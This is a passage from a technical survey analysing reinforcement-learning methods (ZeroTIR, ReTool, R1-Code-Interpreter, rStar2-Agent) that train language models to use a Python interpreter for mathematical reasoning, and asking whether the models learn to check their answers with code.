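Mai and colleagues call their method ZeroTIR. "TIR" stands for tool-integrated reasoning, and "zero" means that no supervised training comes before the reinforcement learning. They started from Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen2.5 base models, with 1.5B, 7B and 32B parameters, whereas *ToRL* used versions specialised in mathematics. They argue that it is harder to see how tool skills develop when the starting model already has them. The reward depended on the outcome, and the models saw no examples of tool use.

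Mai and colleagues call the resulting code use "spontaneous". Their design rules out worked examples as its source, but it may not rule out the prompt. The launch script for a 32B run, which Ecosyste.ms' *openrlhf_async_pipline* (2025) reproduces, selects a prompt template called ZERO_TIR, so the prompt may well have mentioned code.

Mai and colleagues trained with two algorithms, PPO and Reinforce++. PPO trains an extra value network to predict the reward from the text so far. With their settings, a token's advantage depends on how much that prediction changes from one token to the next. Reinforce++ has no value network. It compares the final reward with a baseline, such as a running average, so all tokens in a rollout get roughly the same advantage, as in GRPO.

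In principle, this difference changes how the algorithms reward useless checks. Under PPO, if the value network already predicts that an answer is right, a check that confirms it barely changes the prediction and gets an advantage near zero. Under Reinforce++, the same check gets credit for the correct answer along with the rest of the solution. Mai and colleagues did not count checks under either algorithm, but they found that the 7B models reached similar accuracy with both, after about 400 training steps with Reinforce++ and more than 700 with PPO.

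### The rollout loop and the filter

The rollouts follow the interpreter loop described earlier, and the software counts each block of code that the model opens as one call. A rollout ends when the model finishes its response or boxes an answer, so the model can't check an answer after boxing it. To test an answer, it must first state the answer in prose, then run the test and box the result.

Mai and colleagues describe the call limit in two ways, with different consequences for checking. In their text, the software inserts a notice that the calls have run out, and the model continues in prose. In their algorithm, the rollout ends immediately, without a boxed answer, if the model opens another code block after its last allowed call. Under this version, a model that had solved the problem with its last call would lose the reward if it opened another block to check its answer.

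Mai and colleagues also filtered the problems by having the model produce 16 responses to each one. They dropped a problem from the update if more than 80% or fewer than 20% of the responses were correct, which keeps problems with 4 to 12 correct responses. When almost every response succeeds or almost every one fails, the rewards hardly vary, so they provide little information about which choices helped. A reward of 1 or 0 with success rate p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half the responses are correct but only about 0.06 when one in 16 is. They also use the filter to prevent training from collapsing.

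The filter probably favours useful checks on problems of medium difficulty. At least four of the 16 responses are wrong, so there are errors to catch, and at least four are right, so the model has some chance of replacing a wrong answer with a correct one. But if a check corrects two responses on a problem and the other 14 fail, the success rate is only 12.5%. The filter then discards the problem, and the model learns nothing from either correction.

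### Code use dips before it rises

The share of responses containing code fell early in training, then rose well above its starting level. It reached 89% for the 7B model, close to the 83% that Mai and colleagues list for *ToRL*. They attribute the early drop to the model's initial difficulty writing usable code.

Measurements of the untrained 7B model support this explanation. *SimpleTIR* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that it scored 51.9% on MATH-500 in prose but only 18.0% with an interpreter. Such a model gets less reward when it writes code, so training makes code less common at first. Training still reinforces the programs that lead to correct answers, and as the code improves, using it starts to increase the reward.

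Accuracy rose along with code use, and so did the share of correct answers that involved code. The rise in that share is weak evidence that code helps. If code were equally common in right and wrong responses, an increase from 30% to 80% of all responses would produce the same increase among the right ones.

Comparisons between separately trained models are more informative. The table gives average scores on MATH-500 and six harder competition sets, including AIME 2024 and 2025. ORZ-57k and DeepMath are the sets of training problems. The 32B model without code is Open-Reasoner-Zero, which another team trained.

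| Model | Training | Calls allowed in training | Calls allowed in testing | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | PPO, ORZ-57k | 0 | 0 | 10.6% |
| 1.5B | PPO, ORZ-57k | 2 | 2 | 10.3% |
| 1.5B | PPO, ORZ-57k | 4 | 4 | 16.3% |
| 1.5B | PPO, ORZ-57k | 20 | 20 | 17.2% |
| 7B | PPO, ORZ-57k | 0 | 4 | 22.7% |
| 7B | PPO, ORZ-57k | 20 | 20 | 31.0% |
| 7B | Reinforce++, DeepMath | 2 | 2 | 29.6% |
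| 7B | Reinforce++, DeepMath | 2 | 4 | 29.1% |
| 7B | Reinforce++, DeepMath | 4 | 2 | 31.3% |
| 7B | Reinforce++, DeepMath | 4 | 4 | 32.1% |
| 32B | PPO, ORZ-57k | 0 | 0 | 35.9% |
| 32B | Reinforce++, DeepMath | 2 | 2 | 34.2% |
| 32B | Reinforce++, DeepMath | 2 | 4 | 35.7% |
| 32B | Reinforce++, DeepMath | 4 | 2 | 39.3% |
| 32B | Reinforce++, DeepMath | 4 | 4 | 38.2% |

The two 7B models trained with PPO differ by 8.3 points. The weaker one could make four calls per problem in the test but hardly used them, so the comparison shows the benefit of having learned to use code, not just of having an interpreter. (The paper's figure for code use is 0.143 for this model and 3.490 for the other. Its column is headed "code ratio", but the figure cannot be a share of responses, because it exceeds 1. It cannot be the number of runs per response either, because it reaches 3.686 for a model with a limit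 of two.)

Most of the 8.3 points come from a single small test. On AIME 2024, the model trained without calls solved 4 of 30 problems and the model trained with them solved 15. On AIME 2025, both solved 8. Without AIME 2024, the gap between their averages would be 3.6 points. Luck may also have raised the score of 15, since Xue and colleagues list the 7B ZeroTIR model at 39.6% on AIME 2024, or about 12 problems, in a table where their own scores are averages over 32 attempts.

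The benefit is smaller at 32B. With four calls in training and testing, the model beat Open-Reasoner-Zero by 2.3 points, and with two calls it did slightly worse. On MATH-500, all four 32B models that used code scored below Open-Reasoner-Zero's 90.6%. The training data and algorithm also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of code. Mai and colleagues suggest that larger models solve more problems without code or use it more efficiently, either of which could reduce the benefit.

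### What a single run can and cannot do

Even with high limits, the average number of runs per response usually settled between one and two. A response with a single run can compute its answer by code or test one reached in prose, but it cannot do the first and then check the result with a second program. (One program can solve an equation and put the root back in before printing anything, but the model then has no earlier answer to keep or revise.)

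Suppose that 890 of 1,000 correct responses contain code. More than 801 of them run it once, so fewer than 89 can solve the problem with code and then check the answer in a separate run. Some of those 89 will instead have repaired a crashed program or carried out another step of the calculation. Of the responses that run code once, anywhere from none to all could have used it to test an answer reached in prose, so the rise in the code ratio does not show that checking rose too.

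The AIME 2024 scores suggest that programs supplied many of the answers. Suppose the model trained with 20 calls could solve 4 problems in prose, like the one trained without calls, and used code only to test candidate answers. To reach 15, it would have had to find new answers to 11 of the 26 problems it got wrong, usually without running any more code, which is less likely. Some of the programs could still have been second solutions that replaced an answer in prose, as in *ToRL*'s twelve-ball problem.

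Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) describe the opposite pattern in *ASTER*. In what they call *interaction collapse*, the model does nearly all its reasoning in prose and runs code only for a trivial check at the end. In an online summary, they name Zero-TIR among the methods that often lead to it. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking with an outcome reward and no cold start, the model drifted towards very little tool use. When they rewarded only correct answers that also used a tool, tool use rose at first but often fell back to shallow checks.

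That model started with much stronger reasoning in prose, solving 72.7% of AIME 2025 without tools. It therefore seldom needed a program to find an answer, and a final check was one of the few remaining uses for code. The 7B model that Mai and colleagues trained had much more to gain from computing. A single run may therefore usually be a check in the stronger model and a calculation in the 7B model, although both would count as one call.

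### Why a second run is rare

Mai and colleagues think that early attempts with several code runs received little reward because the code was poor, so the models learned to make one good call instead. This would discourage checks in particular, because a faulty second program can only do harm if the first has already found the right answer.

Xue and colleagues propose a further cause. Interpreter output often looks unlike the text the model saw in pretraining, and after reading it the model becomes more likely to write improbable tokens. The effect builds over several runs. A turn is one stretch of the model's writing between outputs, and in one of their examples the text had become nonsense by the fourth turn. Because the model gets a single reward at the end, a failure in a late turn also lowers the probability of the correct steps before it. They argue that this pushes the model towards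 using a single turn, which is safer.

They therefore excluded a rollout from the update if any of its turns contained neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. Starting from the same general 7B base model as Mai and colleagues, they found that raising the limit from one turn to five improved results, and their model reached 50.5% on AIME 2024. They also report that it learned to cross-check results. Training a base model with an outcome reward therefore does not always lead it to run code only once.

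### Call limits in training and testing

In another experiment, Mai and colleagues trained models with limits of 2, 4 and 8 code calls, then tested each with limits from 1 to 16, averaging scores over 32 attempts per problem. Raising the test limit improved accuracy on every benchmark, but the gains were small between 8 and 16. The model trained with a limit of 8 benefited most. When both were allowed 16 calls, it beat the model trained with a limit of 2 by more than 10 points on the AIME sets and by about 7 on HMMT, the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, though it could do slightly worse than that model when both were allowed only one call.

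Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a 4B model that had a cold start. They trained one version with a limit of 10 calls and another with a limit of 50, then tested both with limits from 2 to 256. With a limit of 256, the version trained with 50 scored 83.0% and the one trained with 10 scored 77.7%. The version trained with 10 did better at low limits. Models seem to learn a way of working that suits the limit they were trained with.

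The scores in the table show this pattern less clearly. Raising the test limit from two calls to four changed the average by −0.5 and +0.8 points for the 7B models and by +1.5 and −1.1 for the 32B models. At both sizes, the model trained with four calls scored higher even when the test allowed only two. These differences could be noise, since most of the competition sets are small and each problem got one attempt.

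The AIME results are hard to reconcile with the finding that most solutions run code only once. Raising the limit in testing from 1 call to 16 should mainly help responses that run code more than once. If fewer than 10% of correct responses do so, the extra calls can account for less than a tenth of the final accuracy, or under 4 points for a model that scores 40%. But if the models trained with 2 and 8 calls scored about the same on AIME when limited to one call, the 8-call model must have gained more than 10 points from the higher limit. In that case, its correct AIME solutions probably ran code several times much more often than the overall figure suggests. Some of the extra runs could have been checks, but the scores do not distinguish checks from repairs or further calculations.

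### Is it a scaling law?

A scaling law in machine learning is usually an equation. For example, researchers may fit error = a × C^(−b) to small training runs, where C is the amount of computation and a and b are constants, and then use the equation to predict the error of a larger run.

Mai and colleagues write that code use, response length and accuracy "scale predictably" with training, but they give no equation for these relationships. They say limited resources kept them to showing that the relationships exist, and leave the "precise mathematical form" to future work. Without it, nobody can calculate a model's final accuracy or code use from the early part of a run.

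The trends do not always go in one direction. Code use falls before it rises. Mai and colleagues call the relation between the call limit and accuracy "strong monotonic", meaning that accuracy never falls as the limit rises, but the 1.5B model scored slightly lower with two calls allowed than with none. Some of the correlations are unsurprising, because quantities that all grow during training will correlate whether or not one causes another, and responses get longer partly because they contain more code and output.

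Mai and colleagues presented the work at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, under the slightly changed title *Agentic RL Scaling Law*, and kept the claim of predictable scaling in the abstract. The results support the more modest claim that, under an outcome reward, these base models learned to use code more often and usually became more accurate, by amounts that varied with model size and the call limit.

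## ReTool and R1-Code-Interpreter: training that starts from worked examples

The models in *ToRL* and ZeroTIR went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. *ReTool* and *R1-Code-Interpreter* first trained their models on worked solutions that mix prose with code. *R1-Code-Interpreter* also measured how often a model's code tried to validate an earlier answer, which can't be determined from the code ratio. But the worked examples, and not only reinforcement learning, could also have taught these models to check their answers with code.

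### Turning prose solutions into code

For ReTool, Feng and colleagues built the cold start by editing existing solutions. They collected long prose solutions from public sources such as the Open-Thoughts dataset, and used human experts and DeepSeek-R1 to filter out invalid ones. They then prompted a language model to replace manual calculations with code and the code's output wherever code would help, and to keep the rest of the reasoning unchanged, "including any unsuccessful attempts". They threw out rewritten solutions that had formatting errors or ended in a wrong answer.

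This procedure probably put some code checks into the examples, because long prose solutions often test an answer before giving it. A prose solution to the earlier equation x³ − 5x² = 98, for instance, might test 7 by working out 343 − 245 by hand. The rewriting model could replace that manual calculation with a program, and the example would then contain a code check that nobody had asked for. Feng and colleagues do not report how many of their examples contain such a check.

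ReTool trained the model on these examples for two passes, then used reinforcement learning with PPO and a reward that depended only on the final answer. The prompt in this stage allowed the model to "selectively write executable Python code" to help its reasoning but did not mention checking. The model may still have learned to check its answers from the examples.

### What the examples and the reward each added

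The main experiments started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. Feng and colleagues averaged the scores over 32 attempts per problem:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond Alibaba's | 26.7% | 11.9% |
| Cold start with code | 40.9% | 34.5% |
| Cold start in prose, then reinforcement learning in prose | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| Cold start with code, then reinforcement learning with code | 67.0% | 49.3% |

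Training on the examples alone brought the model about level with one trained with 1,080 steps of reinforcement learning in prose. Adding 400 steps of reinforcement learning with the interpreter raised its score by another 26.1 points on AIME 2024 and 14.8 on AIME 2025. The gap between the last two rows measures the overall benefit of code, and most of that benefit could come from programs that compute answers rather than check them.

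Training on the examples alone helped much less with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a smaller model specialised in programming. It raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 10.0% to 14.7%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 46.0%. The cold start may still have made the later gain possible. The comparisons do not include a model that learned to use code by reinforcement learning alone, so they do not test this.

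### Calculation, verification and word clouds

Feng and colleagues also tried to find out what the code was for by having a language model, Doubao-1.5-pro, read each program in its context and name its main purpose. They showed the results in two word clouds, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after. They report that calculation and verification were the dominant purposes, and that the purposes became more diverse after training. In the version published at ICLR in 2026, they used Claude Sonnet 4 instead and reached the same conclusions.

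This is better evidence about checking than the code ratio because it separates programs by purpose. However, word clouds cannot show whether verification grew, because the size of a word only roughly indicates how common a purpose is relative to others in the same cloud, and the clouds give no percentages or total.

In a separate analysis of the AIME 2024 responses, Feng and colleagues counted 471 programs before reinforcement learning and 5,010 after it. If checks fell from 30% of the programs to 10%, the word "verification" would shrink, but the number of checks would rise from about 141 to 501. The number of checks would fall only if their share of the programs dropped to less than a tenth of what it was.

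In the same analysis, Claude judged that 406 of the 471 early programs (86.2%) and 4,468 of the 5,010 later ones (89.2%) contributed meaningfully to solving the problem. So the model wrote about ten times as many programs, and by Claude's judgement they were no less useful. The analysis did not separate checks from calculations, though, and a check that confirms a correct answer could reasonably be counted as helpful or unhelpful.

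The label "verification" also doesn't specify what a program checked. One of the printed responses is to a problem about coins of 1, 10 and 25 cents. A greedy method always takes the largest coin that fits, and the task is to count the amounts from 1 to 1,000 cents for which this method uses as few coins as possible. The model wrote a program that compares the greedy method with the best possible one for five amounts. For 42 cents it printed 9 and 6, because the greedy method uses one 25, one 10 and seven 1s, while four 10s and two 1s would be enough. The model was testing its functions before using them on all 1,000 amounts. A classifier could well label this verification, although the part of the response shown contains no answer yet for the program to check.

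### The "aha moment" is a repair

Feng and colleagues found what they call an "aha moment" in the same coin problem. The model's first attempt at this program crashed because it called a function named "greedy" that the program did not define. After reading the error message, the model wrote "Oops, the functions need to be defined in the same scope" and produced a version that ran.

In the terms used here, this is repair: an error message prompted it, and no program tested an answer.

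Feng and colleagues call the behaviour emergent because their data contained no explicit examples of code correction. Their rewriting prompt asked for code that runs, so crashed programs were probably rare in the examples. But it also preserved failed attempts in the reasoning, and a model trained on many solutions that correct a mistake and start again has to generalise only a little to do the same after a crash.

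In the ICLR version, Feng and colleagues measured how often these repairs happened by searching for words such as "oops", "wait" and "correcting" between a failed program and the next one. Repairs became most frequent early in training, then declined and levelled off. The researchers attribute the decline to improvements in the model's code, which left less to repair. Checks of answers need not follow the same curve, because even when the model's Python is flawless, its answer may still need checking.

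### R1-Code-Interpreter: many kinds of task

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Code-Interpreter*, wanted a model that could use code on many kinds of problems. They assembled 144 reasoning and planning tasks, each with over 200 questions, from three existing collections. The tasks include arithmetic puzzles, logic problems and plans for moving objects. They trained on 107 of the tasks and kept the other 37 for testing.

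For its cold start, R1-Code-Interpreter used OpenAI's GPT-4o to solve training questions, with up to five runs of code each. Some prompts let GPT-4o reason freely, and others made it switch between prose and code. The paper kept only solutions with correct answers and favoured those that took several turns, which left about 6,500.

They then trained with GRPO. In the revised version of the paper, a correct answer received a reward of 1, the format of the response added or subtracted 0.1, and a response that went beyond six turns lost 0.1. The reward included nothing for checking an answer. The penalty for extra turns could discourage checking, but it would seldom have applied because most problems took fewer than four runs of code.

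The table gives the average scores of their largest model, with 14 billion parameters, on the 37 test tasks:

| Set-up | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, prose only | 44.1% |
| The same model, given an interpreter | 44.4% |
| After the GPT-4o examples | 60.1% |
| After the examples and GRPO on all problems together (first version) | 64.1% |
| After the examples and GRPO in stages (revised version) | 72.4% |

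Access to an interpreter helped the model very little until it learned to use one, and on the training tasks it lowered the score from 40.8% to 35.9%. The trained model slightly outperformed GPT-4o with OpenAI's own interpreter, which scored 70.9%. It also scored 42.0% on the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025, which were not among its training tasks, compared with 30.0% for the original model answering in prose.

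Training in stages made a large difference. For each problem, Chen and colleagues sampled 20 answers from the model after its cold start, using several mixtures of prose and code, and calculated the share p that were correct. They then gave the problem a score for its "improvement potential":

Π = 4p(1 − p)

A problem with 10 correct answers out of 20 gets the maximum score of 1. One with 2 correct answers gets 4 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36, and one with 0 or 20 gets zero. Training began with the highest-scoring quarter of the problems and added another quarter every 150 steps.

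As with the filter in ZeroTIR, the reason is that the model learns little from rewards that hardly vary. Chen and colleagues prove that the expected squared size of the reward's contribution to an update cannot exceed a quantity proportional to p(1 − p), which is close to zero for problems the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. Their training also includes a small penalty for moving away from a reference model, and on these problems the penalty dominates and pulls the model back towards the reference. The reference is usually the model as it stood after the cold start, in which case the penalty also helps to preserve any checking habit the model learned from the examples.

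### Counting the checks

The first version of the paper, from May 2025, called self-checking emergent but supported this with only one printed response and a general remark about the test questions. Chen and colleagues added a direct measurement in their September 2025 revision.

Chen and colleagues showed GPT-4o the turns of each response, along with the preceding turns, and asked whether the code was trying to validate an earlier answer. They report that the share of responses containing such a check "increases substantially" after GRPO. They plot the shares in a chart but give no percentages in the text.

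Of the measurements described so far, this one comes closest to capturing code-based self-verification, because GPT-4o had to look for code that checked an answer the model had already reached. If GPT-4o judged accurately, a model trained with no reward for checking came to check its answers more often.

A response counts toward the share if its code tried to validate an answer, whether the model then corrected a mistake, confirmed a correct answer or ignored the output. The share could therefore rise without any effect on accuracy.

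The share of responses with a check could also rise because the model reached more answers worth testing. Suppose the model checks only correct answers, and always checks the same fraction of them. When accuracy goes from 60.1% to 72.4%, the share grows by a factor of 72.4 / 60.1 ≈ 1.2, although the model is no more inclined to check than before. "Substantially" suggests an increase of more than a fifth. If so, the model must also have become more inclined to check, but the exact figures are needed to be sure.

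### Replaying a plan in Blocksworld

The printed response is about Blocksworld, a classic planning puzzle. Nine lettered blocks stand in three stacks, and the task is to rearrange them into three given stacks by moving one block at a time from the top of one stack to the top of another.

The model first wrote a program that used depth-first search, which follows one sequence of moves as far as it can before trying another. The sandbox stopped the program when it was still running after 60 seconds. The model then switched to A*, which uses an estimate of the remaining distance to explore promising positions first, and this program found a plan. Next, the model wrote that it would verify the solution, and it created a separate program to replay the moves from the starting position. That program printed "Correct", and the model gave the plan as its answer.

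The replay is a candidate test because it takes the finished plan as input and does no searching. To be sound, it has to check that every block is on top of its stack when it moves and that the final position matches the goal.

However, the plan breaks the rules in the form in which Chen and colleagues print it. They show the first four moves, and the positions can be worked out by hand. The last letter in each stack is the top block:

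| Move | Stack 1 | Stack 2 | Stack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | D | G C A F | B I E H |
| H from 3 to 1 | D H | G C A F | B I E |
| E from 3 to 1 | D H E | G C A F | B I |
| I from 3 to 2 | D H E | G C A F I | B |
| F from 2 to 3 | not allowed | F is under I | |

The fourth move takes F from the second stack, but the third move put I on top of it. Reading the stacks in the other direction does not help, because H would then be at the bottom of its stack and the first move would be illegal.

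There are two likely explanations. The paper may have misprinted the starting position or the moves, in which case the check may have been sound. Or the check may have accepted an illegal plan, which would happen if it removed F from anywhere in the second stack without testing whether F was on top. The paper leaves out most of the checking program, so we can't tell from the printed response which explanation is right. If the second is right, the check wrongly accepted a plan in the paper's main example of self-checking.

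In either case, the check did not change the answer, so the response would have earned the same outcome reward without it.

### Where the habit could have come from

The growth of checking in *R1-Code-Interpreter* is emergent in the sense used here, because it happened during reinforcement learning and the reward gave no credit for it. The prompt suggested using code for "efficient searching, optimization, and computing" but did not mention checking. Chen and colleagues say they deliberately avoided requiring the model to reflect on its work.

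It is much less clear that the behaviour was new, because GPT-4o may have demonstrated it in the worked examples. A preference for solutions with several turns would tend to bring in more checks of computed answers and more repairs. Chen and colleagues also trained their models on Blocksworld, so the examples may have included plans for that puzzle and programs that replayed them. The paper does not report how many of the 6,500 solutions contain a check.

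Removing the preference for several turns, using a single prompt to generate all the examples, and adding an equal number of incorrect solutions each made the trained model less accurate. The model therefore seems to have learned a good deal from how the solutions were organised, not just from seeing correct answers.

When Chen and colleagues left out the examples, the 14B model barely improved during GRPO, even with training in stages. (They call training without examples a "cold start" and training with them a "warm start", which reverses the usage here.) They suggest that the model succeeded too rarely to give GRPO enough useful responses to learn from. They did not report how often this model checked its answers. That data would help most in determining where the checking came from, since checks that became more common without any examples could not have come from GPT-4o.

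ToRL and ZeroTIR show that reinforcement learning can teach a model to use code without worked examples, so whether a model needs them probably depends on the problems it is trained on. Both trained only on mathematics. Chen and colleagues found that the reward rose more clearly when they trained on fewer tasks, and most clearly when they trained only on Game 24, in which the model has to combine four numbers to make 24.

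A cleaner experiment would still start from worked examples but leave out every solution that contains a check. If checks then appeared during GRPO, the examples could not have taught them directly, although pretraining still could have. Hwang and colleagues did something similar for repair in their work on thinking in code, where they dropped all solutions with a failed block of code.

### Does plain reinforcement learning explore enough?

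*Learning Autonomous Code Integration for Math Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues) had already argued in February 2025 that ordinary reinforcement learning is bad at discovering how to mix code and prose. A solution can combine the two in a great many ways, and the only feedback is a single reward at the end, so the model tends to refine what it already does. (This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues who repeated the *ToRL* training.)

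They tested this with the general-purpose Qwen2.5 base model with 7 billion parameters. When they applied reinforcement learning directly, accuracy improved steadily but slowly, and the model used code less than 5% of the time. When they trained it on worked examples first, reinforcement learning helped only for a while. As this reinforcement learning went on, the model also increasingly used code in either nearly all of its attempts at a given problem or hardly any.

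Wang and colleagues conclude that learning to use tools by reinforcement learning from scratch is "inherently inefficient". The ZeroTIR results suggest that this is too strong, since Mai and colleagues saw the code ratio reach 89% with the same kind of base model. The prompt may explain much of the difference. ToRL told its models to use programs, and ZeroTIR probably did something similar, whereas Wang and colleagues wanted the model to decide for itself whether to use them.

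When a model rarely uses code, it also has few chances to learn whether checking its answers with code increases its reward. Suppose one in ten responses with code contains a check. Then 1,000 rollouts will include about 5 checks if 5% of responses use code, and about 40 if 40% do, as in *ToRL* at the start of training.

The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose is to make the model try both approaches. For every problem, it generates several solutions in prose and several with code, the latter prompted by an opening sentence that suggests Python. The success rate of each approach, Q, then helps to decide how often it appears in the training data. The weight of an approach is

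exp(α × π × Q)

where π is the probability that the model would choose the approach unprompted and α is a constant. Dividing each weight by the sum of the two gives the share of the data.

For example, a model might solve a problem 75% of the time when it uses code and 25% of the time when it uses prose, but choose code only 5% of the time. With α set to 4 for illustration, the weights are exp(4 × 0.05 × 0.75) ≈ 1.16 for code and exp(4 × 0.95 × 0.25) ≈ 2.59 for prose. Code then makes up 1.16 / 3.75, or about 31%, of the training data for this problem, instead of 5%. Training on this data makes the model more likely to choose code on similar problems, and the cycle repeats.

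This raised the model's score from 60.4% to 71.4% on MATH-500 and from 13.2% to 22.6% on AIME 2024, compared with the base model reasoning in prose. The trained model also picked the more successful approach about 90% of the time. But the method mainly concerns the choice between prose and code at the start of a solution. Wang and colleagues also saw the model start using code partway through its reasoning, where a check would have to come, but they did not count checks.

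The later results only partly support their view that reinforcement learning stalls after training on worked examples. Feng and colleagues gained 26 points on AIME 2024 at that stage with ordinary PPO. Chen and colleagues at first gained only 4.0 points, but training in stages increased the gain to 12.3 without any special method for exploring mixtures of code and prose. At least part of their difficulty therefore came from the choice and order of the problems.

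The drift towards extremes is a more lasting concern for checking. If a cold start leads the model to end every response to a problem with a check, the average advantage of those checks under GRPO is zero, whether or not they are useful. Training can still favour good checks over bad ones, but the model cannot learn when a check is unnecessary because there are no responses without one for comparison.

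## rStar2-Agent: solving by code, then checking by code

The worked examples used to train the models in *ReTool* and *R1-Code-Interpreter* may have taught them to check answers. Microsoft introduced rStar2-Agent, a mathematics model, in August 2025. Its cold start left out mathematical reasoning, so it is less likely to have learned to check answers from worked solutions. It could also run code many times in one attempt, which let it compute an answer with one program and test it with another.

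### A cold start without reasoning

Shang and colleagues started from Qwen3-14B-Base, an Alibaba model with 14 billion parameters. For the cold start they used about 222,000 examples: 165,000 of tool calls and code, 30,000 of following instructions and 27,000 of ordinary chat. They wanted to teach the model the format of a tool call while keeping its responses short. This training did not improve its mathematics, and afterwards the model solved 3.3% of the problems from AIME 2024 and none from AIME 2025.

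Reinforcement learning lasted 510 steps, with a reward that depended only on the answer. The prompt described the Python tool but did not mention checking. The model could take up to 10 turns per attempt, or 15 in the last stage. For that stage, the researchers also removed every problem the model had solved in all eight attempts.

| Point in training | Limit on response length | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
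|---|---|---|---|
| After the cold start | – | 3.3% | 0% |
| After stage 1 (300 steps) | 8,000 tokens | 72.1% | 64.2% |
| After stage 2 (385 steps) | 12,000 tokens | 77.0% | 64.8% |
| After stage 3 (510 steps) | 12,000 tokens | 80.6% | 69.8% |

These were strong scores for August 2025. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, had 79.8% and 70.0%. But Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, which came from the same base model as rStar2-Agent and reasoned in prose, had 79.3% and 70.4%. The two models differed more clearly in length, with Qwen3-14B using about 60% more tokens per response. They were trained very differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of code, but it does show that a model of this size could reach such scores without checking anything by code.

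The model could still have learned to check its answers in pretraining, and Shang and colleagues do not report how often it did so before reinforcement learning. They suspect that their training cannot extend a model's reasoning beyond what it acquired in pretraining, because the reward collapsed when they trained past step 510 and none of their fixes helped. If they are right, the checking probably comes from pretraining.

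### Keeping the cleanest correct attempts

Under ordinary GRPO, about 10% of the tool calls in Qwen3-14B's correct rollouts continued to fail, as did about 15% of those in Qwen2.5-32B's. Each failed call uses extra tokens because the model has to read the error message and repair the code.

*ToRL* had tried subtracting half a point for failed code, without success. Shang and colleagues rejected such penalties because they can hinder exploration and invite reward hacking. They left the reward alone and changed which rollouts the model learns from, in a method they call GRPO-RoC, short for "resampling on correct":

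1. The model generates 32 rollouts for a problem, twice as many as training will use.
2. The system keeps half of the wrong rollouts, chosen at random, so that the model still learns from many kinds of failure.
3. It gives each correct rollout a penalty for failed tool calls and bad formatting.
4. It keeps half of the correct rollouts, with lower penalties giving a better chance of selection.
5. GRPO computes advantages from the 16 rollouts that remain.

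The penalty has two parts. The first is the share of tool calls that failed, or 0.5 if the rollout contains no calls. The second is 0 for a rollout with exactly one final-answer block and 1 for a rollout with none. If there are several, it is the number of extra blocks divided by the number of turns, capped at 1.

Suppose 12 of the 32 rollouts are correct. Training keeps 6 of them and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. The success rate is 37.5% before and after resampling, so a correct rollout still gets an advantage of +1.29 and a wrong one gets −0.77, as in the earlier example with three correct rollouts out of eight. Resampling changes only which correct rollouts get the credit, whereas a penalty in the reward can give a correct rollout a negative advantage.

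The rule does not mention checking, but it affects which checks survive. These are the penalties for some correct rollouts with a single final-answer block:

| Contents of the rollout | Penalty |
|---|---|
| A program that runs | 0 |
| A program that runs, then a check that runs | 0 |
| Prose only | 0.5 |
| Prose, then a check that runs | 0 |
| A program that runs, then a check that crashes | 0.5 |
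| A program that crashes, then its repair | 0.5 |
| A crash, a repair, then a check that runs | 0.33 |

A check that runs without error therefore improves a rollout's chances of being selected if the rest of the rollout is only prose or includes code that crashed. The rule depends only on whether the code ran, so a check that could never fail counts as much as a sound one. If checks became more common during this training, the selection rule could explain part of the increase.

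To test the method, Shang and colleagues compared it with ordinary GRPO, which used all 16 rollouts it generated per problem. The version with resampling was more accurate on both AIME sets throughout the 300 steps, and its responses were shorter. Tool errors in its correct rollouts also kept falling. The paper presents these results as curves, without a table of scores. Resampling needs twice as many rollouts per step, so part of its lead comes from extra computation, although the shorter responses offset some of that computation. Shang and colleagues did not count checks in this comparison.

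The researchers tried a filter that made correct rollouts less likely to be kept if they repeated the same short sequences of words, but it lowered the model's scores. When they read the rollouts it had flagged, they found that the model sometimes made two similar tool calls with different inputs to verify its results. They considered this desirable and dropped the filter. Because the filter had also flagged other repetition, the drop in scores doesn't show how much the checks helped.

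### The check on 17 and 110

The paper uses a divisibility problem to show how the model works. LIVE by Po-Shen Loh's *2024 AIME I Problem 13* gives the full question. Let p be the least prime whose square divides n⁴ + 1 for some integer n. The task is to find the least positive integer m such that p² divides m⁴ + 1.

The model's first program returned 17 and 110. The model then decided to double-check that 110⁴ + 1 is divisible by 289, which is 17². Its second program returned True, and it answered 110, which is correct. The arithmetic is:

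110⁴ + 1 = 146,410,001 = 289 × 506,609

This is a candidate test, and it proves that 110 meets the divisibility condition. But the question asks for the least prime and the least m, and the program didn't test whether 17 and 110 were the least. Random Math's *problem 13*, a worked solution, finds that m⁴ + 1 is divisible by 289 when m leaves a remainder of 110, 134, 155 or 179 on division by 289. The check would have returned True for any of these. It would also have accepted a larger prime. If a bug had made the search skip 17, the model could have found 41 and 776 and confirmed them, because 776⁴ + 1 is divisible by 41² = 1,681.

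The least possible prime is 17. If an odd prime p divides n⁴ + 1, then n⁴ leaves a remainder of −1 and n⁸ a remainder of 1, so the remainders of the powers of n repeat every eight steps. The length of such a cycle always divides p − 1, so p is one more than a multiple of 8, and the smallest such prime is 17. The prime 2 fails because n⁴ + 1 is never divisible by 4.

A program could have checked both minimums almost as easily. Whether p² divides n⁴ + 1 depends only on the remainder when n is divided by p². To rule out the primes 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, the program would need to test 4 + 9 + 25 + 49 + 121 + 169 = 377 remainders. It would then need to test whether 17² = 289 divides m⁴ + 1 for each m from 1 to 109, for a total of 486 tests.

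The first program presumably found 110 by testing divisibility, so the second repeated a test that 110 had already passed. The check could not have exposed a mistake in the range or order of the search, which was the more likely kind of mistake.

### Uncertain tokens after interpreter output

Shang and colleagues also studied how the trained model responds to the interpreter. They used *entropy*, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token:

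H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of each possible token. If two tokens each have a probability of 50%, the entropy is about 0.69. If one has 99% and the other 1%, it is about 0.06.

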